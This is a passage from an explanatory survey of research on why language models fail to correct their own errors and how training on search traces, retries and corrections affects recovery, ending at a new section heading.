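In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a level s. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and never repairs an error, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, this gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 173 at 99.6%. They note that they share their simplifying assumptions with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in a 2023 talk. That pessimism depends heavily on the assumption that models never repair their errors.

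The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, as an experiment by the same team shows. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had an error-free total in fewer than half of its runs.

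Sinha and colleagues replaced models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a correct history, got worse after a faulty one. The team's explanation is that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to continue a history full of errors with another error. An agent that repeats a failed tool call may be doing something similar.

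Self-conditioning does not change the 36% figure, because an error-free run has no errors to imitate. The 82% figure is too optimistic if a repaired error stays in the history and makes another error more likely. The experiment does not show whether this happens, because the errors in its histories were not followed by corrections.

Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect, raising the share of runs without errors. If half of all tasks never cause an error and the other half cause one at 4% of steps, the average is still 2%, but 56% of runs stay clean. Error rates also vary with the operation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a written counter, adding one at each step, on runs where they fail at the dictionary sums of Sinha and colleagues.

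Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because RL had trained them to produce successful answers rather than the most likely continuation. But the software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history helped the other models too, so the improvement may come partly from the missing history.

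### The same error in two places

The repair rate is central to the arithmetic, but a low rate is hard to interpret. A model may leave an error alone because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. Chat software labels each stretch of text as the user's turn or the model's, so an answer placed in the reply appears to be one the model just wrote.

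In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model ended its turn without correcting the error when it appeared in that turn, but when the same error appeared in the user's message, the model replied that the answer is 2 and explained why.

The blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

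Accuracy is the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If accuracy is zero when the error is in the user's turn, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero. On a set of school maths problems, for example, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of errors when they came from the user and from 1.9% when they were its own, a blind spot of 97%.

Tsui tested 14 open models, none of them in a reasoning mode, on three sets of problems. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The averages behind it also show what happens when Tsui adds the word "Wait" after the model's error:

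| Problems | Items | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths with planted errors | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths with errors from real model output | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models must already have had the ability to correct these errors. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a prompt to reconsider can hardly do harm there. In ordinary use most answers may be right, and a person or a program has to decide when to add the word.

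The two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as who wrote it. An error in the user's message comes before the model begins its reply, whereas an error in the model's turn may come at the end of what looks like a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of role from the effect of position in the conversation.

Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model reads a token it computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Tsui recorded these at the last token of the error and calculated the average difference between the two conditions:

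d = (1/N) Σ (h_own − h_user), summed over N examples,

where each h is the list of activations for one example. Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of it while the model processed its own error raised Llama's accuracy on the school maths from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. A direction calculated from one set of problems also worked on the others in most cases. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes began a new reply before correcting the error, as if its own text had become a user's message.

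This shows that the role affects whether a model uses information it has, at least in the two models tested. It doesn't explain why "Wait" works, because adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction. Tsui suggests that the word has a separate effect, probably learned in pretraining from texts in which such words come before the writer rechecks something.

### Which training data is to blame

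Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data, based partly on a count of correction markers, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on", in public data sets. In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, including OpenAssistant and Tulu 3, the median example contains none, and 95% of examples contain at most one. Reasoning models wrote two other sets, Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, where the medians are 30 and 170.

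These counts are per example. The gap per token is smaller because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. The fine-tuning data for most of the 14 models is unpublished, so the public sets are only a proxy for it.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. The blind spot is a ratio, so it can also shrink because the model gets worse at correcting users' errors, which happened on two of the three problem sets. On the school maths problems, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was the user's, but rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when it was the model's own, so most of the improvement is real. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, which suggests the model learned a general habit of correction rather than new facts.

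Llama's improvement after training on these traces does not prove that it missed its errors because its earlier training data lacked corrections. The traces also came from stronger models and may have taught Llama to keep writing where it would otherwise have stopped. Tsui attributes much, but not all, of the improvement to the corrections themselves.

The success of "Wait" suggests that pretraining on ordinary text had already given models the ability to correct errors, and that fine-tuning on polished answers failed to bring it out. This fits the earlier finding that partly trained OLMo-2 models, which had not been fine-tuned, could often correct errors planted in their reasoning. The evidence that missing failures weaken recovery is therefore stronger for the small, curated sets used in fine-tuning than for the web text used in pretraining. The problem in fine-tuning also takes less data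 to fix, since a few thousand examples made a large difference.

### Errors that models make themselves

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted. Tsui also tested on-policy errors, which are mistakes the models made themselves. These came from two existing collections and were ones that small models had left uncorrected. Tsui showed them to the same models as if a user had written them, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The samples were small, with between 76 and 274 errors each.

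Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model has the knowledge to catch but doesn't. Closing the blind spot may help only a little, because moving the error to the user's turn left 89% to 96% of these natural errors uncorrected. In the fifty-step example, repairing 4.3% to 10.8% of errors would raise the share of successful runs from 36% to 38–41%. The comparison is rough, because these were single answers to hard questions, whereas an agent gets results back from its tools.

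Other tests on natural errors have found higher correction rates. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 16.7% of its own errors, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The DeepSeek model was the most accurate of the three, so its remaining errors were probably harder. A model's detection rate also had little to do with its correction rate. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors, while Claude detected 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, presumably by solving the problem again without pointing out the mistake.

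In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some runs they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or a system memory entry. They tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems each. In 10 combinations, at least one of these outside roles significantly increased how often the model named the claim as wrong, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points in a control test, so repetition alone does not explain the effect. Silent corrections, in which a model fixes an error without mentioning it, complicate this result.

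But the model's final answers barely changed, because it often recalculated the right result without mentioning the error. Tsui, by contrast, found a large effect on final answers. One difference between the studies is that Chen and colleagues told all their models to check their work, even in the baseline, while Tsui did not. Yet Chen and colleagues also report a result much closer to Tsui's. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved, its final answer followed a wrong claim 83% of the time when the claim came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside.

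The same contrast appears in tool use. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) tested 12 models on 968 dialogues and found that they reliably identified errors from the user but struggled to identify errors from the assistant. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may avoid part of the problem because each agent receives another agent's output as outside input.

### A rival account: errors that do not fade

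Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, explain the blind spot by how a disturbance spreads through the model's calculations. They write hₜ for the model's internal state at step t and Jₜ for the matrix that converts a small change in one state into the resulting change in the next. Multiplying the matrices for all T steps gives

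F = J_T ⋯ J₂ J₁.

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If F were applied repeatedly, a small change would die out when ρ is below 1 and could persist or grow otherwise. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1, because its own error then carries forward and makes the wrong continuation look right. They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

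There are serious problems with this account:

- **The two kinds of error.** The proof treats a user's error as text and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. In Tsui's experiment both are inserted text, so the proof relies on a difference that the experiment does not contain.
- **The explanation of "Wait".** The theory says that a marker works if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Petrova and Vejsiu concede that this threshold is meaningless for ρ of 1 or more, which by their own theorem covers every model with a blind spot. They match Tsui's 89.3% by assuming ρ = 0.95, where there should be no blind spot to remove.
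- **The role of fine-tuning.** They classify a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 as trained by RL and argue that RL is what installs self-correction. Tsui describes the distilled models as fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning traces, which would make them evidence that fine-tuning can do it.
- **The numbers.** One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four language models, but the separate figures average about 36%. The paper also describes the size of its improvement as consistent with a "guideline for theoretical papers", which is an odd thing to say about a measurement.

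Errors could still persist in a model's internal state even if this version of the idea is wrong. Comparing ordinary models with reasoning models won't show which account is right, because under both accounts, models fine-tuned on clean data should have a large blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu say that such data pushes ρ above 1.

A better test would keep the model and the error the same, change only the role label, and measure ρ each time. If the model starts correcting the error while ρ stays above 1, the spectral condition is wrong. Measuring ρ before and after Tsui's fine-tuning would show whether correction traces work by lowering it. Researchers could also train a model only on clean solutions, with a penalty that keeps ρ below 1. Under the spectral account, this model would correct its own errors without ever having seen a correction, whereas under Tsui's account the blind spot would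 remain.

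## Small models trained on search traces and on mistakes with retries

Researchers can use small models to test how dead ends and corrections in training text affect a model's behavior. They write a program that generates puzzles, then train one model from scratch on clean solutions and another on text that includes the dead ends. Because they generated all the text, they know exactly what each model was trained on. This comparison isn't possible with a web-scale corpus, because nobody can remove every correction from it.

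### Countdown and Stream of Search

Countdown is a number puzzle based on a television game show. The player has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a given set of numbers, using each number once. With four numbers there are 24 possible first steps (six pairs times four operations), then 12 second steps and 4 third steps, which makes 1,152 paths.

Suppose the target is 32 and the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4. A short search trace could look like this:

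```
Target: 32. Numbers: 25, 30, 3, 4
Try 30 - 25 = 5. Numbers left: 3, 4, 5 (node A)
Go to node A
Try 5 x 4 = 20. Numbers left: 3, 20 (node B)
Go to node B
Try 20 + 3 = 23. Not 32
Go back to node A
Try 5 + 3 = 8. Numbers left: 4, 8 (node C)
Go to node C
Try 8 x 4 = 32. Target reached
```

Node B is a dead end, so the search returns to node A and finishes with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The clean solution has only three lines: 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32.

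For *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 simple solvers to produce such traces. Some searched depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying another, and others breadth-first, comparing several branches at each level. The solvers chose branches by rules of thumb, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. These rules often failed, and only 57% of the 500,000 traces reached the target.

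The team trained a model with 250 million parameters on the traces, and another on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. On new combinations of numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.27% of puzzles, even though its training data contained only 285,000 correct solutions. The model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%.

The team then trained the trace model further on its own attempts. In one method, the model wrote new traces for the training puzzles, and the team fine-tuned it on those that reached the target. Three rounds of this raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A form of RL that also rewarded short traces raised it by about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles on which the original trace had failed, but one of the other solvers could solve many of those puzzles. The models also solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of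 the 12 solvers could solve, which is better evidence that they had gone beyond their training data.

Part of the difference between 51% and 26% may come from the number of attempts each model had. A trace counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in it, and the trace model could write up to 4,096 tokens, enough to try many combinations. The other model had one attempt of a few lines.

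### Searchformer and Guided Stream of Search

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with A-star, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. They used mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked spots and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A Sokoban model with 45 million parameters trained on A-star's traces found a shortest solution for 90.8% of puzzles, compared with 86.8% for a model of the same size trained only on solutions.

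The gap was smaller for larger models. At 175 million parameters, the model trained on traces scored 93.2% and the solution-only model 90.0%, but the solution-only model solved slightly more puzzles if longer solutions also counted. In the mazes, traces helped most when there were 100,000 training examples or fewer. With enough clean solutions, a model can apparently learn much of what the traces would have taught it. The comparisons used the same number of puzzles for both kinds of training, but the traces were at least ten times as long as the solutions, so the models trained on traces saw more text.

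Lehnert and colleagues then had the 45-million-parameter Sokoban model write 32 traces for each training puzzle, and fine-tuned it on the shortest trace that ended in an optimal solution. This taught the model to leave out some of the dead ends in the A-star traces it had first learned from. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions for 93.7% of puzzles, with traces 26.8% shorter than A-star's.

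In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) combined failed searches with correct solutions. A Countdown model solved 73% of training puzzles when given the first correct step and 92% when given two. But the resulting text was unlike what the model would have written itself, and Moon and colleagues worried that training on it could damage the model's ability to search.

Instead, they took one of the model's failed traces and replaced a branch it had explored with the next correct step. They deleted everything after that step, let the model continue, and repeated this until the trace contained all the intermediate steps. In most of these traces, the correct step follows some of the model's own dead ends. Fine-tuning on them raised accuracy by 13 points over the original model, and adding RL increased the gain to 20 points.

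### Backtracking compared with separate attempts

A model trained only on clean solutions can also have many attempts if it answers the same puzzle repeatedly from the beginning. This is called parallel sampling, and the answers do not depend on each other. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared it with backtracking at equal computing cost. They estimate the cost of N answers of T tokens each as

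cost = N × L × (cT + dT(T + 1)/2),

where L is the number of layers in the model, d is the width of each layer and c is the fixed cost of processing one token in one layer. The last term grows with the square of T because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A single trace of 4,000 tokens needs about 8 million such comparisons per layer, whereas 40 answers of 100 tokens need about 200,000. In the team's model with 17 million parameters, the single trace costs about 1.4 times as much in total.

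The model trained on clean solutions did better at every budget in Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of the parallel answers was right. This requires something outside the model to check the answers, which is easy in these games but often harder elsewhere.

They found three reasons for the difference between the games.

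**The traces limited the backtracking model.** It learned from a depth-first solver that solved 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and it tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the solver. The model trained on clean solutions had no search order to copy and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Increasing the parameters from 3 million to 144 million improved the clean-solution model but not the backtracking model. In Sudoku, the solver succeeded on about 97% of puzzles, so the traces left room for larger models to improve. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped in Countdown but did not beat parallel sampling.

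**The traces spelled out too much.** The team trained another Countdown model on traces that skipped one step of the search, so the model had to work out that step internally. It solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, but missed 19 that the original had solved. Its accuracy was close to that of parallel sampling.

**The games differ in depth.** A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. When the team joined two Countdown puzzles into one, the advantage of parallel sampling shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more Sudoku cells, the advantage of backtracking shrank for the 38-million-parameter model, but the result for a smaller model was unclear.

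A model can also change course without training on written dead ends. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal states instead of text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, its favoured answer changed from one stable choice to another. Accuracy was 34% higher on those questions, but the model may have changed course more often on questions it was already better at.

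In Countdown, RL on puzzles the backtracking model had already seen raised its score to nearly 70% at the largest budget, well above the solver it had learned from. RL also made the clean-solution model much better on its first attempt, but its answers became so similar that further attempts added little. Search traces can therefore be a good starting point for RL even when training on them alone works poorly.

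These results weaken the case *Stream of Search* made for search traces, but they weaken the claim about agents less. An agent's task can take dozens of steps, so in depth it is more like Sudoku than Countdown. An agent can also start again only if it can undo its earlier actions, and sampling another answer doesn't restore a deleted file or recall a sent email.

### What a model copies from a trace

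Even when traces improve accuracy, the model may not have learned to recognise a dead end. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with 500 million parameters from scratch on mazes, using A-star traces followed by the path. For some models, they replaced each maze's trace with one from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Models trained on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path.

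The dead ends in these traces cannot have taught the models to escape dead ends in the maze being solved, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the extra computation that more tokens allow. The result does not carry over directly to Countdown, where the solution is part of the trace and a trace from another puzzle would give the wrong answer. But it shows that higher accuracy after training on traces does not prove that a model has learned to recover.

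Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, tested the decision to backtrack more directly. Their main task was 3-SAT, which here meant setting each of 50 variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions all hold. A separate program worked out the consequences of each choice and exposed any contradiction. The model, with about 6 million parameters, only had to choose the next value or go back. The right decision depends only on the current position, which includes a record of the alternatives already tried.

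The team found pairs of runs that had reached the same position by different routes. A model trained in the usual way on complete traces chose the same action in only 71% of the pairs, so its decisions depended partly on the route, which should have made no difference.

They then trained a model on the same traces but blocked it from reading earlier steps when it made a decision. Given only the problem and the current position, this model solved 93.4% of puzzles, while the ordinary model solved 4.8%. The ordinary model was at a disadvantage because it had trained with the history present, but it solved only 16.5% even with the history restored. An ordinary model trained on separate positions instead of complete traces solved 93.0%, so this kind of model can learn the rule, but complete traces let it learn a less reliable one based on what usually came before a backtrack.

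This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, where errors in the history led models to make more. Phua and colleagues suggest that clearing the history might help language models too, though they have not tested this. Their result covers only contradictions that another program has already exposed. They also tried training a model to predict dead ends before any contradiction appeared, but this brought no benefit.

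### Wrong steps followed by a retry

A search algorithm reaches most of its dead ends by exploring branches systematically, not by making mistakes in the ordinary sense. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied something closer to a slip that the writer notices at once. They argue that web text contains few such slips because writers delete the errors they spot.

They used computer-generated word problems in the style of primary-school maths, with easy arithmetic so that the difficulty lay in the order of the steps. Each sentence of a solution calculates one quantity. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the others it depends on. Suppose a box holds three bags, and each bag holds as many coins as a jar. A clean solution calculates the number of coins in the jar, then in each bag, then in the box. A solution with a retry might begin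 to define the number of coins in the box, break off with a special marker that means "go back", and then start with the jar.

The program inserted a false start before each sentence with probability p, called the retry rate. After each false start, it inserted another with the same probability. This gives an average of p/(1 − p) false starts per sentence, or one for every four sentences at a retry rate of 20% and one for every sentence at 50%. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with retries in their data saw fewer problems. The table shows average accuracy over all the tests and accuracy on one of the hardest sets, whose problems took 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training.

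| Retry rate in training | All tests | Problems with 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

The gains came almost entirely on problems that were longer than those in training or different in other ways, because the model trained on error-free data already solved more than 99% of familiar problems. The models were trained on equal amounts of text, so this comparison avoids one weakness of the Searchformer experiments.

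At a retry rate of 20%, a 20-sentence solution in the training data had about five false starts, but the trained model made fewer than 0.3 per problem, because correct steps remained the most likely ones. Even at a rate of 50%, if there are two correct next steps and eight wrong ones, each correct step has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will pick a correct step. The models trained at 50% did retry two to four times per problem. Excluding the wrong steps from the training objective reduced the number of retries but made almost no difference to accuracy.

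### Detecting an error and correcting it

Ye and colleagues also examined whether a model trained only on error-free solutions could detect its mistakes. They trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether the quantity the model had just named could be computed yet. The classifier was right 99% of the time overall and detected about 60% of the model's mistakes. The model therefore often contained information about an error but continued anyway. This fits Tsui's finding that models fail to correct errors they have the knowledge to fix.

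The team then used the classifier to stop the model after a detected error and have it write the sentence again. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy from 78% to only 80%, whereas training on retries raised it to about 95%. Even with a perfect error detector and up to 50 rewrites, accuracy averaged 96.6% over all tests, slightly below the 97.5% of the model trained at the highest retry rate. Retry data may help partly by showing the model which steps are wrong, so that it makes fewer mistakes in the first place.

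The full version of the study, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), tested whether fine-tuning on retry data with a rate of 20% could add the skill to the model trained on error-free data. That model had an accuracy of 91.8% before fine-tuning, compared with 96.2% for a model trained on retries from the start. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, produced average accuracies from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the settings. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy to 96.9%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

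Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should put mistakes and corrections into pretraining. But Tsui reduced Llama's blind spot by 76% with only 5,306 reasoning traces. One explanation is that Llama had already seen some corrections in its web text, whereas the model Ye and colleagues trained on word problems had seen none. If so, their study tested a more extreme shortage of corrections than any real web corpus has.

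Artificial mistakes can work as well as real ones if there are not too many of them. Since errors with reliable corrections are hard to obtain outside synthetic data, the team took a later step from the same correct solution and inserted it early, as if it were a false start. At a retry rate of 10%, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly above the 94.9% for real mistakes. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%, far below the model trained without errors. Some of the inserted steps were already valid at that point in the solution, so at the higher rate the data may have taught the model to abandon good steps.

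### From puzzles to web text

These experiments show that next-token training can teach a model to backtrack and retry, and that a model trained without examples of this can do worse even with the same amount of text. This supports the second step of the claim, that a model recovers less well when its training data contains few failed attempts, in the extreme case where the data contains none. It is much weaker evidence about data that contains a few.

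In all of these experiments, records of search or retrying made up a large part of the training text. Even the 5% retry rate, which added only half a point on the hard problems in the table, put false starts into a large share of the solutions. The rough estimates for web text ranged from 0.001% to 0.2% of tokens, but web text has vastly more tokens in total. Nobody in this line of work mixed a small share of traces into a large body of unrelated text, so the results do not show whether the share of traces or their total amount matters.

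These experiments also don't show whether the skill transfers. A model trained only on Countdown has learned nothing else, and Gandhi and colleagues left open how well search abilities carry over to other subjects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats models trained on records of decisions separately from language models for a similar reason. Later experiments used Countdown with Llama and Qwen models, whose pretraining had covered far more than puzzles.

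Human mistakes also differ from the ones these programs generate. Ye and colleagues' program chose wrong steps at random, so no wrong step became more likely than a correct one. Different people often make the same mistake. If half the solutions in a corpus began with the same wrong step and a quarter began with each of two correct steps, a model that chose the most likely continuation would begin with the wrong step every time and would depend on its ability to correct it.

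The correction in the word problems also comes immediately, after a marker used for nothing else, and the Countdown traces state that 23 is not 32. Neither kind of text explains why an attempt failed. In the debugging session in New York, the programmer had to print the times of the missing orders to find out why her first fix had failed. A model trained on either kind of text would have no example of gathering evidence in that way.

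## Adding records of process to the training of large models

The puzzle experiments used models trained only on puzzles. A developer who adds records of process to a large model starts with one already trained on much of the web, and the habits it learned there can affect how much it gains from RL.

### Two models with the same reinforcement learning

In the 2025 study that counted backtracking in mathematical web pages, Gandhi and colleagues also compared two pretrained models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both with the same RL on Countdown, for 250 steps with four attempts at each puzzle. The models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

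Before RL, Qwen already used more backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining than Llama. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked. This difference in behaviour could explain the gap, because RL cannot strengthen a behaviour that never appears in a successful attempt. But the models differ in many other ways, so the team tried changing Llama's behaviour directly.

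They did this by priming, a small amount of fine-tuning before RL. Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote Countdown solutions that demonstrated chosen behaviours. One set demonstrated backtracking alone, three each combined it with one other behaviour, and one demonstrated all four. Two control sets contained no reasoning; one left it empty, and the other replaced it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the examples with all four behaviours.

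After priming with the sets that contained backtracking, Llama improved substantially during RL and could match Qwen. After priming with either control set, it reached only 30–35%, about the same as without priming. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments had not shown whether traces help only by giving a model more tokens to compute with. In Countdown, extra tokens without reasoning did not help.

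The team also primed Llama with solutions that used all four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer, and this worked as well as priming with correct solutions. A Countdown trace that tries and rejects several combinations records abandoned attempts, whether or not the last one succeeds. However, the RL that followed rewarded only correct answers, so the result does not show that wrong solutions alone can teach a model to solve puzzles.

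The priming experiment comes closer than most experiments on large models to testing the effect of failed attempts in training data. Its main gap is that all five sets of behaviours included backtracking, so the results don't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have been enough without it. The Countdown task also favours trying combinations and checking them. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. They expect the useful behaviours to differ between tasks.

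### Rewritten web pages

Priming on Countdown solutions might teach habits that only work in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried continued pretraining (more next-token training on an already pretrained model) using documents from OpenWebMath. Qwen-2.5-32B sorted the documents into a set that contained the four behaviours and a control set with very few examples of them. It then rewrote every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer, with instructions to keep the behaviours where they were present and not to add them where they were absent. Each set had 8.3 million tokens.

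After the same RL on Countdown, Llama trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen-2.5-3B, while Llama trained on the control set improved little. The same model had rewritten both sets in the same format, so neither the format nor that model's ability can explain the difference by itself.

The rewriting still makes the result harder to interpret. The rewriter, Qwen-2.5-32B, is a larger relative of the model that Llama ended up matching, and a document with several changes of approach may give it more opportunity to add its own way of reasoning than a plain textbook page does. Rewriting can also change who makes the correction. In a forum thread, one person usually corrects another, but a version rewritten as a single train of thought may read as though the writer caught their own error. Repeating the experiment with the selected pages as people wrote them would show how much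 the rewriting contributed.

The first set also mixed backtracking and verification with two behaviours that have little to do with failure. The experiment therefore supports adding written-out reasoning to the training data, but does not isolate the effect of failed attempts.

Both sets were tiny. OpenWebMath is about 1,800 times as large as either, and Llama's original training data probably contained far more changes of approach than they did. If so, a model's habits may depend less on the total amount of such text than on how concentrated it is and how late in training it comes, as Tsui's fine-tuning of Llama also suggested.

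### Reflection during ordinary pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, by researchers at Essential AI, gives a more favourable picture of ordinary web text. They tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, on six data sets covering maths, logic, code and general knowledge, making 240 pairings of version and data set.

In the first test, the model read a chain of reasoning with a planted error, followed by "Wait,", and had to continue. In 231 of the 240 pairings, it reached the right answer at least once. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute (average correlation 0.76). A 7-billion-parameter version trained on only 198 billion tokens showed some reflection in maths, code and logic.

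The second test used the model's own errors. The researchers kept only questions that every version of the same size had answered wrongly, showed each version its failed reasoning and again added "Wait,". For example, a 32-billion-parameter version had to find an input that would make a short Python function produce a given output. It first repeated the output as its answer. After "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and found a correct input.

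The paper's figure of 64.2% is the share of pairings (154 of 240) in which the model corrected at least one of its own errors. The paper describes it as a share of "task attempts", which makes self-correction sound much more common than it was. A version that fixed one error out of several hundred would count as a success for the whole data set.

More pretraining also helped less with these errors. The correlation between computing power and accuracy averaged about 0.36 and was only 0.09 for general-knowledge questions. On every data set, models trained with more computing power were more likely to acknowledge an error, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.88, but they were not much better at fixing it. The selection of questions partly explains the weak improvement, because none of the versions had been able to answer them at first.

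The researchers also tested how much depended on the word "Wait". On one set of maths problems with planted errors, they compared it with no prompt and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after "Wait," approximately followed

A(wait) = e × A(mistake) + (1 − e) × I(none).

Here e is the share of answers in which the model acknowledges the error after "Wait,", A(mistake) is its accuracy after the longer prompt, and I(none) is its accuracy with no prompt on answers that do not mention an error. For instance, if e were 40%, A(mistake) 60% and I(none) 20%, accuracy after "Wait," would be 36%. When a model took "Wait," as a sign of an error, it was about as accurate as when the prompt stated that there was one. The share e increased with pretraining.

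These results are compatible with Llama's poor start in Countdown. The Essential AI researchers mostly measured what a model could do after they had added "Wait,", while Gandhi and colleagues counted what models did unprompted. A model could have the ability but seldom use it, and RL can reward the ability only when the model uses it.

The study does not show that corrections in the web text produced the improvement. It counts every right answer after a planted error as reflection, even if the answer never mentions the error, so better arithmetic alone would raise the score. The researchers also did not compare models trained on different data.

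### Ordered edits without any mistakes

Records of software development contain two things that finished code lacks: the order of the steps and the failures along the way. An experiment from 2024 tested order alone. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, turned finished programs into sequences of edits with a method they call LintSeq. It works backwards from the finished program:

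1. Delete a line at random.
2. Run a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it.
3. Delete any lines that now cause new errors, and check again until there are none.
4. Repeat until nothing is left.

The reversed sequence builds a program from nothing through insertions alone, without introducing a new linter error at any stage. Applied to the sales report in New York, LintSeq would build the final query piece by piece, with no wrong guess, slow query or return to an earlier version.

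Piterbarg and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on about 88,900 programming tasks, once with whole programs as answers and once with edit sequences, for the same number of training steps. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, training on edit sequences raised first-attempt accuracy from 9.1% to 12.8% for the 150-million-parameter model and from 11.3% to 13.4% for the 400-million-parameter model. The standard errors were mostly around two points, so these gains are uncertain. With ten attempts per problem, the smaller model's gain was clearer, from 13.5% to 20.6%, because its answers varied more.

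The training data contained no failures, so the gains must have come from the order and format of the edits. Order and format could also explain the gains in later projects that trained models on development histories.

### How pull requests become training text

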